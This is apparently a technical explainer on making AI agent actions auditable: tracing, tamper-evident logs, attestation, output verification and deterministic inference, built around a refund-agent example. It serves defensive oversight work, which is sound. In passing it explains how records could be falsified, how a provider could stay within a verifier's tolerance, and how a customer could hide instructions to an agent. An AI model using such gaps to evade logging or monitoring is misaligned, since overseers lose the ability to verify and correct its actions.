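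If software decides whether to keep a trace when the run starts, it can use only the attributes available then. OpenTelemetry lists five that should be available: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of them shows whether the agent will pay out money. If the software decides after the run ends, it can keep every trace that contains a `pay_refund` span. The common rule of keeping only traces with errors or slow requests would have discarded the camera refund's trace, since every step succeeded.

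A log can store either the text itself or a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. A hash of the policy document would have shown which version the agent read, if the retailer had kept its old policies for comparison. Hashes don't hide short values well, because anyone can hash every amount from 1 to 1,000 euros and look for a match. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret number, prevents this.

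Storing each text once under its hash also saves space, because every model call repeats the context of the calls before it. In the estimate below, a span takes one kilobyte without its content, and a token takes four bytes. The first model call has a context of 3,000 tokens, of which 2,500 are instructions and tool definitions. The next four calls have contexts of 5,000, 5,500, 6,000 and 6,500 tokens, which also include a policy document of 1,800 tokens, the tools' results and the model's earlier outputs. Each call generates 200 tokens.

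| What the retailer keeps | Per run | Per day | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans without content | 12 KB | 120 MB | 22 GB |
| Spans, and each distinct text once | 22 KB | 220 MB | 40 GB |
| Spans, and the full text of every call | 120 KB | 1.2 GB | 220 GB |
| All of that, and the probability of every possible token | 100 MB | 1 TB | 183 TB |

An ordinary laptop could hold six months of full text, so limited storage is a weak reason to leave content out of a system like this. Longer runs need more storage. If each of n calls adds d tokens to the context, recording every call in full takes d × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. A coding agent that makes 200 calls and adds 1,000 tokens each time would need about 80 megabytes per run, although the distinct text is only 0.8 megabytes.

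Engineers can remove names and card numbers in the agent's software or later in the pipeline. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) describes redaction in the collector, a program that receives spans from many sources and forwards them to the store. This keeps the redaction rules in one place, but the personal data leaves the agent before it is removed. Replacing each name with a consistent code instead of a blank lets an investigator see that two refunds went to the same person.

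### What ordinary traces omit

Even a trace with full content can leave out retries and fallbacks. Client libraries often retry failed calls automatically, and if the span covers the whole library call, three attempts look like one slow, successful call. A gateway may switch to another model when the usual one is overloaded, and the trace shows this only if the gateway reports which model actually responded. According to OpenTelemetry, the recorded provider may also differ from the actual one, because many companies' models are accessible through the same interface.

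Approvals go unrecorded unless someone deliberately logs them. Anthropic's Agent SDK has a span for the time a tool call waits for permission, and a log event that shows whether the call was allowed. The retailer's approval dashboard would need its own tracing. The SDK's default identity fields describe the credential the application uses to reach Anthropic, so if one application serves many people, its engineers have to add the user's identity to each request. Otherwise, every action will appear to come from the same account.

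Traces also have a subtler omission. Nian and colleagues, citing a 2026 paper by Zhao, point out that a trace shows what the steps did, but investigators have to infer how they depended on one another. In the refund tree, the policy search and the calculation are siblings. Their shared parent shows that the agent started both, but no link shows that the calculation used the policy.

An execution provenance graph adds such links. Here it would connect the payment to the calculation, and the calculation to last year's policy and the order. OpenTelemetry lets a span link to spans other than its parent, so engineers could store the graph within the trace. However, the software can only list the texts in the model's context, which also included the customer's message. The graph cannot show which of these texts affected the model's output.

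Tools run by other companies leave another gap in the record. Many agents reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. OpenTelemetry has conventions for recording both ends of an MCP connection and for passing the trace identifier between them, but Wang stresses that not every MCP implementation follows these conventions. If the other company's server emits no spans, the retailer can record its own request and the reply, but not what the server did in between.

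It is hard to say how common these gaps are. Nian and colleagues studied the question indirectly by scanning the source code of six open-source projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct). Their scanner, Agent Audit, reported 617 security findings and rated 269 critical. In 64 per cent of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without validating it. They argue that such software is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, since an attacker who can run commands through a tool may also be able to change the log, but the scan did not test what the projects log. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and several projects are research code rather than products.

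### Recovering responsibility without a log

Sometimes the log is lost. For instance, several agents may write parts of a report, which someone then pastes into an email without any record of which agent wrote what. Nian and colleagues tested a method for such cases called implicit execution tracing. While an agent generates text, a secret key slightly shifts its token probabilities, leaving a statistical pattern specific to that agent. An auditor who holds the keys moves a window along the finished text, scores each stretch against every key and looks for the points where the best-matching key changes.

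In tests with four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent. The segments it recovered overlapped with the true ones by 81 to 84 per cent, and it scored 0.91 to 0.95 for recovering the order of the agents' segments.

In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution scored only 22 to 24 per cent, against 0 to 4 per cent for the baseline methods. Guessing at random among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25 per cent of the time. The baselines scored below that, which suggests that the measure was stricter than picking one agent, but the result is still too weak a basis for assigning blame.

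The method also requires someone to install the keys before the text is generated and keep them safe afterwards, and a customer who rents a model usually cannot alter its token probabilities. It identifies which agent wrote a passage but does not record what the agents did. In the refund case, it might show which agent told the customer to expect 480 euros, but not whether a clerk had approved the payment. Nian and colleagues accept that it does not replace good logging.

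### Privacy against completeness

Holloran recommends keeping prompts out of traces by default, and Anthropic advises its customers to leave content capture off unless they have approved their observability systems for storing that data. However, OpenObserve points out that engineers usually need the prompt and the answer to explain a bad answer from a model, whereas they can usually fix a slow database query without reading the data in it. According to *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector for Office agents*, Anthropic's Office agents send full audit data, including prompts, to a collector that the customer runs. The customer then controls encryption and retention, but this does not reduce the amount of personal data in the record.

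Much of the most useful content isn't personal, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. The camera refund went wrong because of a policy document, which the retailer could keep indefinitely without harming anyone's privacy. The same is usually true of system instructions and tool definitions. The amount paid, the amount owed and the approver's staff number relate to individuals, but they reveal far less than a customer's letters. Together with the policy version, they would be enough to check whether most of the refund rules were followed.

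The retailer may also need to answer questions that nobody foresaw. For example, only the full text of a customer's message would show whether she had hidden instructions to the agent in it. The retailer could therefore keep complete messages in a separate store that few people can open, delete them once the period for disputing a refund has passed, and keep the amounts, versions and approvals for longer.

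## Making the record hard to falsify

If the engineer who forgot to load this year's refund policy can also edit the log, he could change one entry to make it look as if the search returned the current version. The overpayment would then appear to be the model's mistake. Preventing every administrator from doing this is difficult, so most designs aim for a tamper-evident record, in which an auditor can detect an alteration afterwards.

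### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function computes the hash of a text. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, which programmers usually write as 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing even one character of the text gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

Hashing each entry separately would achieve little, because the engineer could replace an entry and its hash together. In a hash chain, each hash also depends on the one before it:

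h_i = SHA-256(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the new entry, h_{i−1} is the previous hash, and ‖ means the software joins the two before hashing them. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) studies a system that keeps such a chain of decisions about agents' tool calls. The system converts each entry to a standard form before hashing it, because putting the same fields in a different order would change the hash.

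The table shows three entries from the camera refund, with invented hashes shortened to four digits. The last column shows what an auditor would calculate if the engineer changed "2025" to "2026" in the first entry.

| Entry | Record | Stored hash | Recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search returned the 2025 refund policy | 7b1e | c094 |
| 2 | Model calculated a refund of 480 euros | 3fa8 | 61d7 |
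| 3 | Agent paid 480 euros | e25c | 0b9f |

If the engineer leaves the stored hashes alone, the auditor finds a mismatch at entry 1. If he replaces 7b1e with c094, the mismatch moves to entry 2, whose stored hash depends on 7b1e. To hide the edit, he has to replace every hash from entry 1 to the end of the log.

Recalculating the hashes is easy because the formula is public and needs no secret, and an ordinary computer can recalculate a million of them in a few seconds. Anyone who can write to the whole log can therefore produce a false but consistent chain.

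### Signatures and witnesses

One remedy is to sign the latest hash. Creating a digital signature requires a private key, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Because the latest hash depends on every earlier entry, one signature covers the whole log. An engineer without the private key can still rewrite the chain but cannot sign the new final hash.

But someone at the retailer has the key. *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, the documentation for a program that checks agents' tool calls, points out that anyone who holds a software signing key can build a valid chain after the fact. A signature therefore gives a customer little protection against the retailer, although it does protect the retailer against most of its staff.

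That requires someone outside the company to keep a copy of the hash. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan that keeps a hash-chained log of an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. It can also import OpenTelemetry spans, so the retailer could use it with the traces it already collects. An outside witness periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. If the retailer later rewrites an entry covered by the witness's copy, the log's hash will no longer match the witness's. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a witness service, but any party the customer trusts could store the entry count and hash.

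The retailer can still rewrite whatever it has added since the witness's last copy. In the system Shaw tested, signed checkpoints lagged behind the log by up to several hundred entries. With a nightly copy, the retailer could change the day's refunds until that evening. An hourly copy would be better and would cost almost nothing more. The retailer also has to start signing early because, as Nian and colleagues note, signing an old log does not show that nobody altered it beforehand.

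### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

A hash chain makes it awkward for an outsider to check a single entry. To show the customer's lawyer that the 480-euro payment is in a log of a million entries, the retailer would have to hand over every entry from the payment to the latest signed hash, including other customers' refunds.

A Merkle tree solves this problem. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. The retailer signs the root or gives it to a witness. A log of eight entries looks like this:

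```
                      root
            ┌──────────┴──────────┐
         H(1–4)                H(5–8)
       ┌────┴────┐           ┌────┴────┐
    H(1–2)    H(3–4)      H(5–6)    H(7–8)
     ┌┴┐       ┌┴┐         ┌┴┐       ┌┴┐
    h1 h2     h3 h4       h5 h6     h7 h8
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the retailer gives the lawyer the entry and three hashes: h4, H(1–2) and H(5–8). She hashes the entry to get h3 and combines h3 with h4 to get H(3–4). She then combines H(1–2) with H(3–4) to get H(1–4), and H(1–4) with H(5–8) to get the root. If this root matches the one the retailer signed, the entry was in the log when the retailer signed it.

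Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes. The proof doesn't show the lawyer any other customer's refund. Shaw's system combines the two structures by adding each entry to a chain as it arrives and periodically signing a Merkle root for a range of entries.

Hashes also make it easier to delete personal data. Deleting a customer's letter breaks the chain if an entry contains the letter itself, but not if it contains only the letter's hash. Halo-record, for example, keeps only hashes and redacted summaries of the values that an agent handles. It finds the personal data to redact by matching common patterns, so it may miss data in unusual formats.

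### Missing and false entries

The witness stores the number of entries because a chain is still valid after its last entries are deleted. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test of a signed log. The checks caught a forged signature and changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or arguments, but not the deletion of the last entries.

Entries can also disappear without anyone cheating. Databases can run faster by reporting an entry as saved before it has reached the disk. Shaw set up a database this way and killed it during five test runs. Seven decisions the system had already sent to its clients vanished from the log, yet every chain still passed verification. If one of those decisions had allowed a refund, the money would have gone out with no log entry showing who authorised it.

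Shaw then tested a stricter rule, under which the system answers only after the entry is safely on disk and otherwise returns an error. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, he crashed, froze, slowed or cut off parts of the system. No decision that a client received was missing from the log. The experiments ran on one laptop and did not include a power cut.

Under the strict rule, the log may instead contain decisions that nobody acted on. In Shaw's runs, 287 requests had a logged decision but received no answer, and another 4,548 were answered after the two-second deadline, when a client would already have given up. A log entry that allows a payment therefore does not show that the payment took place.

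Actions that bypass the recording software leave no entry, so checking the chain cannot reveal them. The retailer can at least look for missing payments by comparing its log with statements from its payment company, which has its own reasons to record every payment. There is usually no such independent record of what an agent read or which documents it searched.

A complete log may also be false. If someone had labelled last year's policy as the current one, the agent's software would have recorded the wrong version, and the hashes would have protected that incorrect record from tampering. An auditor needs a history of changes to the system to find out how the wrong label got there. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) provides an open-source Python library for keeping one. Its tamper-evident log covers changes to models,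 prompts, search indexes and safety rules, and records who approved each change and why. It would complement the logs of agent runs that halo-record and Aegis produce.

### What protection costs

Nian and colleagues cite a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds as evidence that tamper-evident records are practical. The figure comes from *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), which shares two authors with Nian's paper. Yuan, Su and Zhao passed 1,000 consecutive tool calls through Aegis, their program for intercepting calls, on a local deployment. The overhead was below 14.7 milliseconds for 95 per cent of calls and below 23.1 for 99 per cent. A model call typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds, so users would be unlikely to notice the added delay.

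However, most of the 8.3 milliseconds went to extracting text from the tool's arguments, sending it to the checking server and back, classifying the risk and applying the rules. Yuan and colleagues do not list hashing or signing among the timed steps.

Other measurements suggest that the cryptography adds even less delay. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports about 0.1 milliseconds to create a signature and less than 0.015 milliseconds to extend a hash chain. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, all the checks for a request with one tool call took about 0.17 milliseconds. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports a higher figure of 0.8 milliseconds to seal a record with a Merkle hash, out of a total overhead of 2.7 milliseconds.

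Waiting for the disk causes the larger delay. *Authenticated Workflows* describes a system that avoids this wait by writing its audit log in the background, but this risks the kind of loss that Shaw demonstrated. Under Shaw's strict rule, writing the entry took up about 45 per cent of the server's time per decision at low load. Each customer organisation has its own chain, and its entries must be processed one at a time because each needs the hash of the one before. One chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99 per cent of requests within half a second.

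That is plenty for the retailer, which needs about one decision every three seconds on average if each of its 10,000 daily refunds involves three tool calls. A company with thousands of busy agents would have to split its log into several chains or write entries in batches.

### Whether the named model ran

The retailer's log contains the model name reported by the provider. To save money, a provider could answer some requests with a smaller model, or with a version of the named model whose weights it had rounded to fewer digits, and the log would then preserve the wrong name.

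To sign a model file, the publisher hashes the file that contains the weights and signs the hash. The operator recalculates the hash before loading the file. This detects whether someone has altered or swapped the file, but it does not show an outsider which file the operator loaded. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar point from OPAQUE, a company that sells secure computing software, that having a model's public weights does not prove that the approved model ran unmodified.

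Hardware attestation is meant to let customers check which software a provider is running. Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator cannot normally read or change. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the approved software. The customer also sends a fresh random number for the processor to include in the signed report, so the provider cannot reuse an old one.

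TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed common format for such evidence about agents. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it would govern the specification, which OPAQUE contributed after developing it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The project's page, *TRACE v0.1*, gives an example record for a payment agent, whose main parts are as follows.

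| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights |
| Runtime | Type of processor and hash of the software it loaded |
| Policy | Hash of the rules for tool calls, and whether the software enforced them |
| Tool transcript | Hash of the tool calls, and how many there were |
| Build provenance | Which build system produced the software |
| Appraisal | An independent verifier's judgement of the evidence |
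| Transparency | Address of an entry in a public Merkle-tree register |

The record contains only the hash of the tool calls, so the retailer would still have to keep the calls themselves. But the number of calls and the entry in a public register would make it harder to remove a payment from the log later. The format is still a developer preview and may change before version 1.0. The Linux Foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads of the format's software package in ten weeks, but this is weak evidence of use because automated systems can download a package many times. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format for an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning that also works with attestation and public registers.

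The recorded hash of the weights does not prove which model ran if the agent runs on the retailer's attested server but calls a model on the provider's machines. The retailer's processor cannot measure those weights, so its attestation covers only the software that recorded whatever hash the provider supplied. To prove which model ran, the provider would have to attest its own servers, including the chips that run the model.

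Even then, the customer has to trust the hardware. The Agentic AI Foundation, which promotes open standards for agents, acknowledges the threat from a device costing less than $1,000 that sits between a processor and its memory. Installing one requires physical access to the machine, which outsiders rarely have, but the provider the customer wanted to check does have it.

A hash taken when software loads doesn't detect later changes to it. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from an American non-profit research organisation, therefore separates evidence about the hardware and firmware, the application as installed, and the running system. An attacker who changes a program in memory after it starts would not alter the first two kinds of evidence.

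None of this evidence shows whether the agent behaved well. The retailer's refund agent could have run the approved model and software on genuine hardware and still paid 480 euros. If an attested policy hash covered the refund policy itself, an auditor could see that the hash matched last year's document. But the policy in a TRACE record governs which tool calls the software allows, and the rule in force allowed any refund up to the price paid.

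### Checking an output by recomputing it

An auditor who has the model's weights can check a provider by running the recorded text through the model again, which requires no special hardware. An ordinary hash of the activations would be useless for this check, because the same request can give slightly different results on different machines, and even the smallest difference would change the hash completely.

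*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar fingerprints for similar inputs. The provider stores a fingerprint of the model's activations while it generates an answer. The auditor then runs the prompt and answer through the approved model and checks whether the resulting activations match the fingerprint within a set tolerance. She already has the whole answer, so she can process its tokens together instead of generating them one by one. According to the documentation for Prime Intellect's *TOPLOC* software, the check is up to 100 times faster than the original generation.

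In the researchers' tests, the method detected every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of chip. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Storing the activations for the same 32 tokens would take about 262 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model (32 × 4,096 numbers of two bytes each). A refund run that generates 1,000 tokens would need about 8 kilobytes of fingerprints.

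A perfect score covers only the changes the researchers tried, and a provider who knows the tolerance could look for a cheaper model that stays within it. The provider could also run the right model but tamper with how it chooses tokens. The auditor's activations would still match, because she calculates them from the tokens the provider chose.

She doesn't need to check every answer. If a provider uses a cheaper model for one request in a hundred, and the method always detects the switch, checking 300 random requests gives her a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99^300). The provider must hand over all the fingerprints, or a Merkle root of them, before learning which requests she will check.

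The main obstacle is access to the weights. Anyone can check a provider that serves an open model, but for a closed model the retailer would depend on the provider or on an auditor the provider had given access. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer. But for models with billions of parameters, these proofs can take hundreds of seconds per query, which is too slow for a refund agent that makes five model calls per customer.

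## Making a generation repeatable

An auditor who recomputes a model's answer has to allow for small numerical differences, because a busy server may not produce the same numbers twice. Most of these differences have no effect, but occasionally one changes a token and the rest of the answer with it. This can happen even at temperature zero, the usual setting for greedy decoding. If an engineer corrects the refund policy and resends the camera customer's request, the model may answer 320 euros, and the engineer won't know whether the correction or a numerical difference produced that answer.

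### Why the order of addition matters

Language models calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The processor rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Horace He gives an extreme example in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025):

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

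0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

When a processor adds 0.1, 10^20 and −10^20, rounding loses the 0.1 unless the two large numbers cancel first. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Generating a token requires a huge number of sums, many with thousands of terms. GPUs, the chips that run most large models, divide this work among many cores. Suppose a chip that keeps only three significant digits has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4.

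| Division of work | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One core adds the numbers in turn | 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and so do the next two additions | 1,000 |
| Two cores add two numbers each | 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000; 4 + 4 = 8; 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010 | 1,010 |

The main cause of the variation is batching. People often blame cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical every time. To use the chip efficiently, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. Each core computes whole sums if the batch is large enough to keep all the cores busy. Otherwise, the software splits each sum between several cores, which changes the order of addition. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' traffic can change the order of addition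 in the refund agent's calculation, though none of their text gets into its answer.

The resulting differences matter when two tokens have almost the same score. If `lookup_order` scores 14.251 and `escalate_case` scores 14.250, a change of 0.002 in either score can reverse their order.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the model gave Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

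Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found a similar pattern with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a server that was also handling other requests. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens but had little in common after the first mismatch. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. An early rounding difference can change the steps that follow and the final answer.

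### Batch-invariant routines

A routine is batch-invariant if it gives a request bit-identical results whatever the size of the batch. To achieve this, engineers have to fix the order of addition in three kinds of operation:

- **Normalisation**, which rescales the numbers inside the model. One core handles each token's whole sum, even if other cores are idle.
- **Matrix multiplication.** The software divides the work in the same way for every batch size, and doesn't split long sums when the batch is small.
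- **Attention**, which combines information from earlier tokens. The software splits long contexts into pieces of fixed size. A context of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of four pieces of 250 on one occasion and two of 500 on another.

With these routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. On one GPU, a small model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved attention routine. Thinking Machines Lab had not tried hard to optimise the routines, and reported that matrix multiplication lost about 20 per cent of its speed. On the GPU and matrix sizes that Gond and colleagues tested, batch-invariant matrix multiplication reached 194 trillion operations a second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard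 library.

Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes based on this approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's version. Gond and colleagues found that this version processed 24 to 36 per cent fewer tokens per second on large jobs. Under heavy live traffic, the median response time rose from 2.8 to 10.6 seconds.

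Better engineering may remove much of this slowdown. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes batch-invariant routines for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its engineers replaced the standard matrix library and wrote two attention routines. One handles each sequence on a single core. The other spreads the last few sequences over several cores that would otherwise be idle, but adds the numbers in the same order. DeepSeek calls the attention overhead negligible, and reports that its matrix multiplication matches or beats the usual split method in most major scenarios. It gives no figure for the overall slowdown.

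Repeating a generation sampled at a temperature above zero also requires repeating its random draws. If all the requests in a batch share one generator, the random numbers used for one request can depend on the other requests. SGLang instead calculates each request's numbers from that request's seed, much as Mahale's keys do for each step of a run.

### Checking the tokens afterwards

A batch-invariant mode slows down every request in the batch, including requests that don't need to be repeatable. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together in SGLang, which generated 931 tokens a second when none had to be repeatable and 415 when one did.

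Their alternative, LLM-42, uses the fast routines and corrects the occasional token that they change:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the usual way but does not release them.
2. It runs these tokens through the model again, in a check that always processes the same number of tokens, so the order of addition is always the same.
3. If the check gives the same tokens, the server releases them. If they differ at the twentieth token, say, it releases the first nineteen and the check's own choice for the twentieth. It discards the rest and continues from there.

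The server also replaces the intermediate results it stored while generating the tokens with those from the check. Otherwise, small differences could carry over and change a later token.

Like an auditor's check with TOPLOC, this check takes fairly little compute because the server already has the tokens. Using longer windows reduces the compute further, but each mismatch then wastes more work. The server regenerated about 7 per cent of its output with windows of 32 tokens, compared with 46 per cent with windows of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests at once.

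In the test where one of the eleven requests had to be repeatable, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second. When every request had to be repeatable, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one workload, where it was 6 per cent slower. These results come from a single small model. If the retailer ran its own model, LLM-42 would suit it, because the retailer could request repeatability only for the calls that lead to a payment.

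The retailer would have to turn on the repeatable mode before anything went wrong. An engineer who uses it later to rerun the camera request will get the same answer every time, but that answer may differ from the one the customer got from the ordinary server.

### Models spread over several GPUs

Large models often run on several GPUs, each of which adds up part of a sum before the software combines the parts. Moving from two GPUs to four therefore changes the order of addition, even if the batch stays the same.

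Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solve this with a fixed summation tree. For eight partial results, the tree is:

((p1 + p2) + (p3 + p4)) + ((p5 + p6) + (p7 + p8))

Two GPUs would each calculate one half of this formula, and four would each calculate one of the inner pairs. The additions and the rounding are the same in both cases.

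Zhang and colleagues ran several models with one, two, four or eight GPUs and three batch sizes, keeping the random seed fixed. With ordinary software, Qwen3-8B gave twelve different answers in the twelve set-ups. Batch-invariant routines reduced this to about eight on average, and adding the fixed tree reduced it to one. Together, the two methods increased response times by 22 to 63 per cent.

Changing the number of GPUs also moved Qwen3-8B's score on a 2024 mathematics competition by more than four percentage points. The competition has only 30 questions, so the difference amounts to one or two answers, but that would be enough to reverse a close comparison between two models.

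Reinforcement learning gives companies a stronger reason than audits to make arithmetic match across programs. One program generates answers and another uses their probabilities to adjust the model's weights. The two often use different numbers of GPUs, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same answer. When Zhang and colleagues removed the difference, a small model scored 73 per cent on school mathematics problems, compared with 60 per cent using ordinary arithmetic. DeepSeek also built its routines partly to make training reproducible. Auditors may eventually benefit from tools that developers adopted for training.

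### Specifying the whole engine

Even when the batch stays the same, a server can change the order of addition by processing a long prompt in chunks or by reusing stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. The refund agent's five model calls share much of their context, so its server would probably reuse results often. If an engineer reran one call on an empty server, the server would have to calculate everything from scratch.

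Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define determinism for the whole serving program. They hold fixed the weights, number format, hardware and software. Each request has a view V, the ordered list of the scores and tokens it receives. The program is deterministic if, for any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial state of the random sampler:

V₁ is a prefix of V₂, or V₂ is a prefix of V₁

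The scores must match in every bit. The definition refers to prefixes because one run may stop before the other.

They then tested existing programs by comparing complete sets of scores under four kinds of variation. The table shows how many comparisons matched for Gemma3-4B, a small open model. FA3 and Triton are alternative attention routines.

| Program and mode | Different batches | Prompt in chunks | Generated text reread as a prompt | Stored results reused |
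|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

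The existing modes did much better with Llama-3.1-8B, where three of the four passed every test. Unlike Llama, Gemma has some layers that attend only to nearby tokens. With FA3, the longest request in the batch determined whether both programs used a special routine for those layers, so one long request could change the arithmetic for the rest of the batch. A mismatch in the scores usually leaves the text unchanged, and Qin and colleagues do not regard all these mismatches as bugs. But the mismatches show that an operator can't assume a "deterministic" setting works for every model.

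The column on rereading generated text matters to auditors. If rereading an answer gave exactly the same numbers as generating it, an auditor with the same hardware and software as the provider could compare ordinary hashes and would not need TOPLOC's tolerance.

Qin and colleagues built Vosti, a serving program that always uses the same routines for a given model and machine. It reuses stored results only after checking that the earlier text matches exactly. A computer-checked proof shows that scheduling and storage cannot change a request's scores, as long as the GPU routines behave as specified. A separate analyser checks the routines. The proof for the main program has about 65,000 lines, covers 14,000 lines of code, and assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly.

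Vosti generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the default modes of both vLLM and SGLang. Its guarantee does not hold across different GPU types, compiler versions or number formats. Nor does it cover output quality, since, as Qin and colleagues point out, a program that always returned zeros would be perfectly deterministic.

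### Images

The same prompt and seed don't always give the same picture, though people who generate images often assume they do. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in November with six text-to-image models on three types of GPU, generating each image alone and then as part of a batch. Repeating a run exactly, with the same batch, gave bit-identical images in every check. Generating an image in a batch instead of alone changed it in nearly every case.

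The table shows the average structural similarity (1 means identical) between the two versions for runs with 100 prompts. The columns give the number format. Diffusion models gradually turn random noise into a picture, while autoregressive models generate it token by token.

| Model | Type | 16-bit (bf16) | 8-bit (fp8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1 | Diffusion | 1 | 0.69 |
| FLUX 3 Klein | Diffusion | 0.999 | 0.89 |
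| SDXL | Diffusion | 0.88 | Not tested |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Diffusion | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Emu3.5 | Autoregressive | 0.60 | Not tested |
| Janus-Pro-7B | Autoregressive | 0.42 | Not tested |

The autoregressive models probably change more because, as in text, one different token affects all the later ones, though Conde and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis. Their prompts included many fine stripes and grids, which are especially sensitive to small numerical changes, so ordinary photographs might vary less.

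Most of the changed images were as good as the originals, but some were wrong. Qwen-Image drew a scoreboard correctly when it generated the image alone but corrupted the digits when it generated the image in a batch. A retailer using such a model to make price labels would have to check the finished images, because a correct test image would not guarantee a correct one in production.

No complete fix exists yet for these image models. Conde and colleagues corrected individual operations, but no complete image pipeline became batch-invariant as a result. Generating one image at a time makes the output repeatable on a given type of GPU, but it is slower. Changing the GPU type altered every Janus-Pro image they compared, and the same happened in a separate test of HiDream-O1. Anyone who wants to regenerate a disputed picture therefore needs the batch size, number format and GPU type as well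 as the prompt and seed.

### What a developer can fix

A developer who rents a model through a hosted service controls only some of the conditions.

| What to fix | On the developer's own server | Through a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact weights | A dated version, if the provider offers one |
| Arithmetic | Number format, type and number of GPUs, software versions, attention routine, batch-invariant mode | Usually nothing |
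| Choice of tokens | Temperature, seed and any limit on which tokens the software may sample | The same settings, if available |
| Context | System instructions, messages, tool definitions, retrieved documents and memory | The same, except for anything the provider adds |
| Agent software | Rules for reading the model's output, retries and time limits | The same |

Hydari and Iqbal note that providers may describe their seed settings as best-effort, because the machines behind the service can change. The developer can at least record any fingerprint of the serving stack that the provider returns, so she can tell when a change on the provider's side may have caused a comparison to fail.

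She should also store every original output, since she may not be able to generate it again. To find out how much the service's outputs vary, she can send the same request many times, at busy and quiet hours, and count the different refund amounts rather than the different wordings.

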